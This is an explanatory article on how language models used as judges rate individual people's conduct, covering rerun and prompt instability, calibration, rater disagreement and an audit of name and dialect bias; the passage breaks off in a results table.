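# Reliability and fairness of language models judging individual people's conduct

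## How a language model turns a person's words into a rating

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue any text it is given. Language models are familiar as chatbots, but organisations also use them to judge people's conduct. An organisation gives the model something a person wrote or said, asks how civil, professional or honest it was, and gets back a score or a label. That score or label is a conduct rating, and a model used this way is a judge model. Forums, employers and police departments can act on conduct ratings, so it matters how the ratings are produced and what conclusions they can support.

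### From a message to a consequence

In an invented example, Ruth Keller, an accountant, writes to a colleague in the office chat: "Third time now. The figures are wrong again. I sent you the right ones on Monday. Fix it before noon." Her company runs the day's chat through a judge model every night.

The model receives one long text containing Keller's message, any context the company chose to attach (such as the previous ten messages, or names and job titles), the instructions, and the scale. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides a rating task into an item, instructions and permitted answers. The instructions can contain very little detail. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025), three models rated the politeness of office emails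 from 1 to 5. The shortest of the study's three prompts was fifteen words long and did not specify who was writing to whom or what counted as polite.

Other systems work from a full written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. Older classifiers had to infer the policy from thousands of examples that people had labelled. A written policy is much easier to change, though OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better.

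The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. The model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software may then draw the next token at random according to those probabilities. The usual formula gives token i the probability

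p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the "temperature". The lower the temperature, the more the top-scoring token dominates.

Suppose that for Keller's message the probabilities are 5% for a rating of 1, 45% for a 2, 40% for a 3 and 10% for a 4. The company sees only one rating, and a second run might well produce a different one. If the software alerts a manager whenever the rating is 2 or below, the same message triggers an alert in half of all runs. The difference between a 2 and a 3 would hardly matter on its own, but with this threshold it determines whether the manager is alerted.

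At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so Keller gets a 2 and an alert every night. The constant rating hides the near-tie between 2 and 3 from the company. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this "fixed randomness". Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *GYROval* (2026), warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs even at temperature zero. One reason is small numerical differences between computing runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities and found it negligible near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The probabilities of Keller's 2 and 3 both fall in that range, which suggests that borderline messages are the most likely to get a different rating when rerun.

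Many judge models write out some reasoning before the rating, so sampling begins with that reasoning. If the model happens to produce "abrupt" instead of "direct", the rest of the answer builds on that word. Other software then has to turn the text into a verdict. Brown and colleagues used a follow-up prompt to extract the number. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a simpler method, adding an instruction that makes the reply end in VIOLATION or SAFE.

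The organisation decides what happens next. OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide how, if at all, to use the model's conclusions. Keller's manager may read the message and do nothing, or may put a note in her file without reading it. Any resulting consequence for the person rated, from a removed post to a dismissal, counts as enforcement.

### A message, an episode, a person

The alert concerned four sentences. Asking whether a *message* is curt assumes fairly little: that the text is complete and the scale is clear.

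Whether Keller treated her colleague badly that week is a question about an *episode*, and answering it from the record assumes that the record holds the whole exchange. If the colleague had twice promised corrected figures by phone, the chat log would contain "third time now" but not the reason for it. Some evidence suggests that a message's context carries information its words lack. In *When Large Language Models Do Not Work*, Chen and Yu (2025) built a detector of toxicity, aggression and personal attacks on the English Wikipedia that used structural context as well as text. It outperformed 12 language models that had only the text. A detector built for one site probably has other advantages too, so context may not explain the whole difference.

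Judging whether Keller is an uncivil *person* requires more assumptions. Her messages have to be a fair sample of her conduct, and her job must not explain the pattern in them. An accountant who chases late figures, for example, will send more reminders than a designer. The model's errors also have to cancel out. If the model wrongly flags 2% of acceptable messages, someone who writes 1,000 acceptable messages a year will get about 20 false flags, while someone who writes 100 will get about two. The number of flags therefore depends partly on how many messages a person writes.

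Dividing by the number of messages fixes that, but it doesn't remove an error that repeats. If the model treats Keller's habit of skipping the greeting as hostility, it will do so every time, and the average over a thousand messages will be as wrong as a single rating while seeming far more reliable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains that in the grading of short science answers, errors that a judge model repeats within one answer are mixed with the real differences between answers, and no statistic computed from the verdicts alone can separate them. By the same logic, ratings alone couldn't distinguish a repeated misreading of someone's style from a trait of that person.

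### Tone, civility and honesty

The *tone* of Keller's message is largely in the words, so a stranger can tell that it is curt. But the standard for judging tone depends partly on the model. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compared which workplace emails different models preferred, and in three of its scenarios the stronger models favoured more tactful emails than the weaker ones did. Emails written by people averaged 3.04 on a seven-point tact scale, below the range that GPT-4o preferred. Keller's ratings could therefore fall after a software upgrade even if she writes the same way.

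*Civility* depends on a group's norms. "Fix it before noon" may be ordinary speech on a trading desk but rude in a parish office. Bormann (2022) notes that most scholars agree that incivility violates norms but disagree about which ones. *Experienced Incivility in the Workplace* (Yao, Lim and colleagues, 2022), which analyses 105 samples of workers, uses the standard workplace definition of incivility as low-intensity behaviour that breaks norms of mutual respect and whose intent to harm is ambiguous. In its example, someone jokes about a colleague's clumsiness, and the colleague cannot tell whether the joke is malicious or an attempt at humour. A judge model that has only the text is in no better position to tell.

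People's ratings of an insult depend partly on its context. In *Incivility Does Not Exist*, Vargiu, Nai and Garzia (2025) showed 1,884 Americans sets of tweets by invented politicians. Each set ended in an insult or ridicule, and the researchers varied the details around it. On a 100-point scale, respondents rated an attack 4.2 points more uncivil when the politician claimed to value strength over kindness, and 3.6 points more when the campaign was already nasty. The researchers had predicted the opposite in both cases. Respondents rated attacks from their own party 2.7 points less uncivil than attacks from an undisclosed party, and attacks from the other party 3.9 points more uncivil. These shifts are modest beside a standard deviation of 23 points, and the title overstates the effect, but a shift of three or four points is enough to move a borderline case across a threshold.

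Models may also apply a norm more rigidly than the people who live with it. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), models often enforced named cultural norms in everyday situations where human respondents left more room for personal preference.

A judge of *honesty* needs facts from outside the text and some evidence of intent. Nothing in the sentence "I sent you the right ones on Monday" shows whether it is true, but Keller's outbox would. Even if the sentence is false, she may have misremembered. On the usual definition, a lie requires that the speaker believes the statement is false and intends the listener to accept it.

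Checking statements against a record can also fail. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a multi-agent AI system in which the judge model marked an agent as stating a falsehood when it was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judge models made the same error under the same scoring method, so a better model would not have fixed it. The check looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, but the study was about what the agent itself asserted. The same check could wrongly flag an employee who writes "Tom told the client we had shipped, and we hadn't."

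### Reliability, validity, calibration and fairness

*Run-to-run reliability* is how closely a model's ratings match when it gets the same text and instructions again. It is separate from prompt sensitivity, which is how much a rating changes when someone rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. Zhu points out that repeated runs of a single prompt measure only sampling noise, so a model can give consistent ratings across those runs and still change its ratings when the prompt is reworded.

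The share of verdicts on which two runs agree is a flattering measure, because two runs that pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Say that Keller's company rates 1,000 messages twice, each run flags 10% of them, and the runs agree on 92%:

| | Second run flags | Second run passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run flags | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First run passes | 40 | 860 | 900 |
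| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If each run had scattered its flags at random, both would flag a message with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 82%. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available:

κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

The top row of the table shows what 0.56 means for the people concerned. The second run cleared 40 of the 100 messages that the first run flagged.

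Kappa also depends on the mix of messages. If each run had flagged half of them, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. In Zhu's simulations, another reliability statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at one fixed error rate, only because the set of answers being judged changed. A kappa measured on one office's chat is therefore a poor guide to kappa at another office.

*Validity* is whether the rating measures the quality it names. A model that returned "civil" for every message would have perfect reliability and no validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on scientific claims, using harmless edits, which should not change the verdict, and meaningful edits, which should. At a matched level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.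 The judges were rating overclaiming in science, so the figures do not carry over to civility, but the method does. Keller's rating should stay the same when someone changes the line breaks and drop when someone adds "you idiot".

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several other ways to test validity, drawn from the social sciences, including whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same thing and whether it predicts what it should. An employer could check, for instance, whether the messages with low ratings are the ones recipients complain about. A model's ratings might pass that test when averaged over twenty runs, while the ratings from a single run, which is all Keller's manager sees, might still be close to chance.

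*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives verdicts with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty stress that such a model can still be unreliable, giving different verdicts on the same case from run to run. It can also be useless for telling cases apart. If 10% of an office's messages are uncivil, a model that rated every message 10% likely to be uncivil would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone identify the uncivil ones.

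One of the two main measures of *fairness* here compares false-flag rates, the share of acceptable messages that the system marks as violations. If it flags 20 of 1,000 acceptable messages from the Leeds office and 60 of 1,000 from Glasgow, the rates are 2% and 6%, so an acceptable message from Glasgow is three times as likely to be flagged. Overall accuracy can hide uneven errors like these. Zhu's judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, erred on 4.7% of its checks overall, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and rejected 0.1% of the points they contained. Those errors favoured the writer, but equally lopsided errors in conduct ratings could work against the person being rated.

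The other measure is whether paired texts get equal ratings. A tester changes one feature, such as the name at the bottom of the message, and compares the two ratings. This doesn't require agreement on the correct rating, but it covers only the features the tester thinks to change. A model could ignore names and still flag messages from Glasgow more often because it scores a local phrase as rude. Equal false-flag rates can also mislead. If members of one group write more carefully because they expect complaints, a model that scores them a point too low may still flag both groups equally often. A model that rates every message as civil would also pass both tests.

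### Why "accuracy" is hard to define for civility

Measuring false-flag rates and calibration requires a known right answer. For civility, that answer has to come from people, and people disagree. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites older figures on how closely raters agree. Raters of Wikipedia talk-page comments reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.5 (a measure related to kappa, where 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached only 0.38.

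Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, but apparently most does not. The annotators behind *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences between compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and the annotators accepted that the opposing answer rested on a valid reading. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which raters split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 73.1% of the pairs who chose different labels, both raters had highlighted substantially the same words, so they disagreed about where to draw the line between the two labels.

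Suppose five colleagues read Keller's message and three call it uncivil. The usual practice is to treat the majority label as correct, so a model that answers "civil" is marked wrong, even though two of the five agree with it and no answer could match more than three. Brown and colleagues measure this disagreement with normalised entropy, −Σ p log p / log n, where p is the share of raters who chose each label and n is the number of labels. Unanimity gives 0, an even split between two labels gives 1, and three against two gives 0.97. In their tests of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, this entropy was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched a given rater, ahead of the choice of model, the prompt and the rater's demographics. They acknowledge that part of this effect is arithmetic, since even the best answer matches fewer raters when the raters disagree. Still,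 a low accuracy score may reflect a poor model or only a set of messages that people disagree about.

A single rater may also find more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues trace this to missing context and vague criteria. They argue that forcing a choice between yes and no makes things worse, because people and models choose differently when both answers seem reasonable. In their toxicity test of eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first and Mistral Small second to last when raters had to pick one answer. When the researchers counted every answer a rater found reasonable, Mistral Small came first and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did 30% worse. Both models are old now, and the change in ranking reflects the scoring method more than either model.

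They propose a "Maybe" option, with instructions to use it whenever both yes and no are reasonable. They prove that without one, nobody can recover the raters' actual range of views from the yes-or-no answers. Whoever uses the ratings then has to decide how to treat a Maybe. A website that filters comments might reasonably remove those rated Maybe. An employer should probably not hold a Maybe against an employee, since a message that two colleagues in five find unobjectionable is weak grounds for a note in Keller's file.

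## Scoring the same text again: reruns, reworded instructions and stated confidence

A tester can check a judge model's consistency without a correct answer to compare against, by submitting the same text again and comparing the ratings. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) did this with three freely downloadable models and found that most of their ratings fell short of the usual standard for reliable measurement. The models were rating machine-written summaries and chatbot answers, not people's conduct.

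### Three runs of the same judge

In the first task, the judges answered yes or no to whether a summary contradicted the news article it summarised. In the second, they scored 1,700 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. In the third, they read two chatbots' answers to the same pair of questions and picked a winner or declared a tie. Each judge did each task three times with the same prompt and settings. Early trials with up to ten runs showed similar reliability.

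The measure was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement).

If two labels are equally common, two runs would disagree on half the texts by chance. An alpha of 0.33 then means that the runs disagree on about a third of the texts, and an alpha of 0.79 means that they disagree on about a tenth. Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8. The table gives alpha for the first and third tasks, followed by accuracy on the first task, which is the average of the accuracy on good summaries and the accuracy on bad ones.

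| Judge model | Alpha, summary errors | Alpha, chatbot comparisons | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3, the steadiest of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons.

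Reliability also depended on which quality the models rated. On the 1-to-5 scales, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 gave consistent scores across reruns for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were inconsistent on fluency. A model that reliably spots insults may therefore be much less reliable at rating professionalism.

Haldar and Hockenmaier recommend combining several runs, since a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. They also warn that switching off sampling, so that the model always gives the same answer, lowers accuracy. The evidence for this warning is thin, because the drops were 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single-run results. One fixed answer seems to be about as accurate as one sampled answer, and a majority vote of three seems somewhat more accurate than either.

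Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had already argued against relying on a single run in December 2024. Their judge models picked the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times. In a preliminary test, agreement among three judges ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across the 100 runs, but half of the runs fell between 0.40 and 0.47.

Their main measure was McDonald's omega, which comes from psychological testing. When the errors in different runs are independent, it is

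ω = (Σλ)² / ((Σλ)² + Σθ),

where λ is how strongly a run reflects the judgment that all the runs share, and θ is the run's noise. Omega describes the runs taken together. If every run is half signal and half noise (λ = 1, θ = 1), a single run has a reliability of 0.5, but 100 runs have an omega of 10,000/10,100, or 0.99. A high omega is therefore compatible with a very unreliable single rating.

### Newer models, and verdicts on conduct

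Some newer models are much more consistent across reruns. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Eight models judged whether each reply would have changed the poster's mind. Over three runs at a temperature of 0.1, seven had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings) between 0.74 and 0.90. The eighth, MiniMax-M2.5, had a kappa of 0.44 and gave the same answer in all three runs on only 58.5% of replies.

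GPT-4o-mini was the most repeatable model, at 0.90, but it agreed least with what the posters had reported, with a kappa of 0.08. GPT-5.5 agreed most, with a kappa of only 0.18.

In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026), three models predicted how 340 survey respondents had answered questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person, such as age and party. When the models predicted answers on whether vaccines are safe, agreement across ten runs (alpha) was 0.97 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini. Consistent predictions were again not necessarily accurate, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when 4% had.

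Predicting whether an argument will persuade someone, or what a stranger thinks of vaccines, is a different task from judging whether someone behaved badly, so the figures from these two tasks don't necessarily apply to conduct ratings.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B each judged every post three times at a temperature of 0.4, choosing among five verdicts such as "self at fault" and "no one at fault". Self-disagreement ranged from 4% to 13% across the models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most consistent, and DeepSeek V3 changed its verdict most often.

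These models, all from 2024 or early 2025, gave most posts the same verdict each time, which is more consistent than *Rating Roulette* might suggest. But the posts were at least 1,000 characters long and described a whole dispute, though only from one side. A curt message like Keller's gives a model far less information, and the study doesn't show how often ratings of such messages would change.

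### Temperature zero and close calls

Setting the temperature to zero would give Keller the same 2 every night, but it would only hide how close the model is to giving a 3. Any small change that makes 3 more likely than 2 would still change the score.

Verdicts can also change between runs at that setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often this happens. Four judges compared chatbot answers ten times each, with the model version held constant. On one set of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the changes come from how cloud services batch requests and spread them over different hardware, but did not isolate the cause. All four judges ran on Google's cloud, so the figures may differ for other providers.

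Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on the comparisons where its answer ever changed, so all the changes came from roughly one comparison in eight.

Nearly all the disagreement between reruns should come from messages that the model could rate either way. If a model flags a message with probability p on each run, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and about 2% when p is 0.99.

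Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) observed the same thing more directly in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. One of their judges, Jev, returns a probability instead of text, as a classifier does. In its simplest form, a probability of 0.5 or more counts as a yes. They ran Jev five times over 819 judgments of students' chemistry answers. Most of the probabilities moved a little between runs, but only about 3% of the verdicts changed. Every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6, close enough to the cutoff for a small change to reverse it.

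In a small spot check, the same study reran GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that runs only at a temperature of 1. The model repeated 71 of its 82 verdicts on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies.

The share of verdicts that change on a rerun therefore depends heavily on how many close calls the test contains. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of a judge's outcomes changed on an identical rerun, far above Gemini's 4.9%. However, the study deliberately compared two chatbots of nearly equal quality, and it predicts less change when one is plainly better. It also offers an untested hypothesis that, in safety review, the verdicts that change may be those on contested cases, where a correct verdict is most needed. If so, a forum that sends a judge model only borderline posts should expect a larger share of verdicts to change than one that sends every post.

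Different models also disagree on the harder cases. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models applied the written moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and agreed least on the posts that had been moderated. When two models disagreed on a decision, they also tended to cite different rules, which suggests that a written policy can be read in more than one way.

Averages over many texts can stay steady even when individual scores change. Ayyagari found that the leading group in Gemini's ranking of ten chatbots was identical in all ten runs, because the individual changes largely cancelled out. A company could likewise get the same average civility score every night while the software flagged a partly different set of people.

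### Rewording the instructions

Two competent people would word a judge model's instructions differently, and *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, 2026) shows how much the wording can matter even when reruns look perfectly consistent. Six open models read six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions and decided for each one whether a facilitator should encourage someone, discourage someone, do both or not intervene. This is close to a forum moderator's job, though the models were judging the need to intervene, not scoring a person.

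Every model gave identical answers when run five times with the same instructions and with fixed random seeds, which control sampling. Across five versions of the instructions, agreement between versions ranged from 0.42 to 0.98, where 1 means identical answers.

Two of those versions warned the model against intervening too much, which ought to change some answers, so they were not neutral rewordings. The "concise" and "descriptive" versions make a fairer comparison, and agreement between them ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 depending on the model. The 0.42 was for Qwen2.5 7B, between the descriptive version and one that used role-play. The larger Qwen2.5 32B was also inconsistent, scoring 0.62 on the same pair.

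Tsirmpas and colleagues conclude that the judgments were broadly consistent. That conclusion seems reasonable for a study of overall tendencies, but less so for individual cases. If the score is the share of matching labels, an agreement of 0.71 means nearly three in ten discussions got a different decision because of how someone phrased the request.

Human experts were fairly consistent in the same study. The researchers repeated some excerpts without telling them, and eight of the ten experts gave the same label every time. The other two did so 89% and 67% of the time. Those percentages could come from as few as nine repeats per person, so the comparison with the models is rough. The researchers also didn't reword the experts' guidelines to see whether their labels would change.

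Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a similar gap between reruns and changes to the task. Trivial edits to a post, such as a different weather detail or one irrelevant sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as a rerun would. Changing who narrated the conflict had a much larger effect. They also asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate field for standing instructions), or dropped the instructions and let the model respond freely. Verdicts under the structured versions agreed only 67.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.55.

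The sample probably exaggerates that instability, because it had equal numbers of four verdicts, including "no one at fault", the verdict most likely to change, and because most of its posts were edited versions. Only 35.7% of cases got the same verdict in all three task versions, but this figure includes the free-form answers, which another model converted into verdicts. When two people did that conversion by hand, they agreed on 66% of answers. Still, the gap between 4–13% for reruns and about 32% for a change in task structure is too large to be explained by sampling noise alone.

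The form of the question can also affect how many innocent statements a model flags. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested three models that are now very old, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on implicit hate speech, meaning prejudice expressed without slurs. It asked them the same question in five forms: yes or no, a choice between A and B, a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral", a verdict with an explanation, and a verdict that also named the target.

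With the fill-in-the-blank version, Llama 2 flagged too many statements as hateful on all three datasets. Its recall (the share of hateful statements it caught) exceeded its precision (the share of its flags that were right) by 12 to 33 points. When the instructions asked for an explanation, recall and precision were roughly equal. No format worked best for every model. Many of the non-hateful statements in these datasets merely mentioned a group or a sensitive topic, such as a headline reporting that vandals had attacked the home of Black women.

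Instructions that assign the model a personality can change its judgments. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned 16 personality types to four small models, and their hate speech labels varied with the personality even at temperature zero. Assigning a personality changes more than an instruction's wording, but many real instructions begin by telling the model what sort of person to be.

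The order of the facts can matter. Huang and Lee moved each respondent's party to the front of the profile and wrote the prompt in a formal survey style, keeping the facts the same. On a question about federal oversight of vaccines, these changes raised the models' agreement with people's real answers by 0.07 to 0.18 on a weighted kappa. An employer who lists a worker's job title before the message instead of after it makes the same kind of choice, probably without noticing.

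### What averaging removes

Averaging a model's ratings over several runs reduces random variation. Suppose its ratings of one message have a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs, slightly more than the 0.74 that the probabilities for Keller's message imply. If the runs are independent, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of 0.8/√n, which is about 0.27 for nine runs.

Now suppose the model is also 0.5 points too harsh on this message, perhaps because it mistakes a dialect for rudeness. Every run contains the same 0.5, so the average does too. The typical total error combines the two parts:

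one run: √(0.8² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.94

nine runs: √(0.27² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.57

No number of further runs can bring it below 0.5.

Averaging can make an unfair result more likely. Say the message deserves a 3.0, the model's ratings centre on 2.5, and the software alerts a manager to anything below 2.75. If the scale allows fractions and the ratings follow a bell curve, a single run triggers the unwarranted alert about 62% of the time. The average of nine runs triggers it about 83% of the time, because averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes lifts a rating above 2.75.

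A majority vote has a similar limit. It helps when most runs are right, as they were in Haldar and Hockenmaier's first task, and makes errors more likely when most are wrong. It makes no difference for Keller's message, because each run has a 50% chance of producing an alert, and so does a majority of nine runs. At temperature zero, voting rarely changes the result because the nine runs nearly always give the same answer.

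In one case from the facilitation study, a user arguing about gender roles and childcare aimed a crude, graphic description of pregnancy at another user. All ten experts wanted a facilitator to discourage this, but three of the six models recommended encouragement and a fourth recommended both. These models gave identical answers on every rerun in the test, so asking them nine times would probably have produced the same bad advice each time.

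Averaging scores over several wordings of the instructions can remove more error than averaging over reruns of a single wording, because it also reduces the error caused by how each version happens to be phrased. It does not remove error that all the wordings share.

### Stated confidence

Another way to catch doubtful ratings is to ask the model how sure it is. A company could then ignore any alert below, say, 90% confidence. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

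Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a model's confidence on implicit hate speech. The first was a percentage the model stated. The second was the share of answers that agreed when the researchers varied the prompt or its examples. The third was the probability the model assigned to its answer token, which developers of closed models often don't release.

They measured two different things. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is a coin toss. These are GPT-3.5 Turbo's results on the hardest and easiest of the three datasets:

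| Source of confidence | Calibration error, hard set | AUC, hard set | Calibration error, easy set | AUC, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.054 | 0.58 | 0.144 | 0.79 |
| Agreement between answers | 0.170 | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.70 |
| Token probability | 0.151 | 0.67 | 0.045 | 0.96 |

Each kind of confidence stayed within a narrow range however hard the statements were, and on the hard set the stated percentages happened to be close to the model's accuracy. They therefore look well calibrated there, but they barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.58). Mixtral's stated confidence was the least informative. Its AUC was 0.50 on all three datasets, so a cut-off based on it would have been no better than discarding verdicts at random.

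On the hard set in the second row, repeated answers usually agreed with one another even when they were wrong. Agreement therefore overstated accuracy more than the other two measures did, and five matching verdicts are weaker evidence of a correct judgment than they appear.

The models may have copied their stated confidence from the prompt, which contained six worked examples with confidences between 60% and 90%. Models without such examples tend to be far more confident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-following models, asked only for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If the company used a model like that, its 90% rule would filter out almost nothing.

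Larger and newer models have the problem too, at least on general questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. The benchmark did not cover hate speech or civility, so it remains uncertain how well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy there.

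Training may be part of the cause. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on instructions and human feedback pushes stated confidence towards certainty. It also finds that the tested models had a well-calibrated internal signal of whether they were right, but this signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the stated percentage. Adjusting the stated percentage to match the internal signal reduced calibration error considerably. An organisation that gets only text from a commercial model can't make that adjustment.

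A second model's agreement is not a dependable check either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors with three language models' judgments of the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the cases counted as errors were actually disputed.

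Disagreement among people also limits how confident a model should be that a message is uncivil. If three of five colleagues call Keller's message uncivil, a sensible confidence in that label is about 60%. A model that reports 95% is overconfident, even though it chose the majority's label.

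## Names and dialect: an audit of nineteen models

Averaging can't remove an error that a model repeats on every run, and such an error does the most harm when it keeps affecting the same people. Suppose one of Ruth Keller's colleagues sends the same complaint in African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. "The figures are wrong again" becomes "The figures wrong again", with no other change. A judge model might rate that version lower every night. It might also rate the same message differently depending on whether the sender is named Emily or Tamika.

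In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested for both problems in 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The models made about four million yes-or-no judgments between January and March 2026. Names had small effects on the answers, and dialect had very large ones.

### How the audit worked

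The first experiment used 211 short self-introductions with a blank for the name. After the greeting, one of them continues: "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Törnberg filled the blank from a list of 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), and paired each minority name with a White name of the same sex. The model then answered one of 39 questions, such as whether the person was aggressive, intelligent or hireable. Törnberg instructed it to answer yes if the description was more likely than not to be true.

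The second experiment used 35 texts, each written in both standard American English and African American English. Fifteen were introductions, and 20 were short messages that expressed frustration or confronted someone. The African American English versions drew on nine documented features, including "ain't", multiple negation ("I don't want nothing") and leaving out forms of "to be", as in "The figures wrong again". The models answered 14 questions about the introductions and judged the messages for toxicity and anger.

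Both experiments are paired tests, and both measure a yes-rate gap:

gap = share of yes answers for the minority name or dialect − share of yes answers for the White name or standard English.

If a model labels 23% of people with Black names and 22% of people with White names as aggressive, the gap is +0.01, or one percentage point.

With 19 models, 39 questions and four minority groups, the names experiment involved 2,964 separate tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 148 of them would look significant even if names made no difference at all. Törnberg therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the tests by p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if names made no difference), starting with the smallest. At the usual setting, it then finds the largest rank k for which

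p(k) ≤ 0.05 × k / 2,964.

The rule counts every test up to that rank as significant and is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. In the names experiment 116 tests passed, so the cutoff was a p-value of roughly 0.002.

### Small gaps for names, large gaps for dialect

The two experiments shared some questions, so the sizes of the two effects can be compared. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over the 19 models.

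| Question | Gap, Black name | Models with a significant gap | Gap, African American English | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | 1 | −77.4 | 19 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | 1 | −68.8 | 19 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | 0 | −30.5 | 14 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | 7 | −14.8 | 9 |

The counts of significant models aren't strictly comparable, because the correction for multiple testing covered 2,964 tests in the names experiment and 16 per model in the dialect experiment. But the gaps for professional tone differ between the experiments by a factor of more than 80, so the correction hardly matters there.

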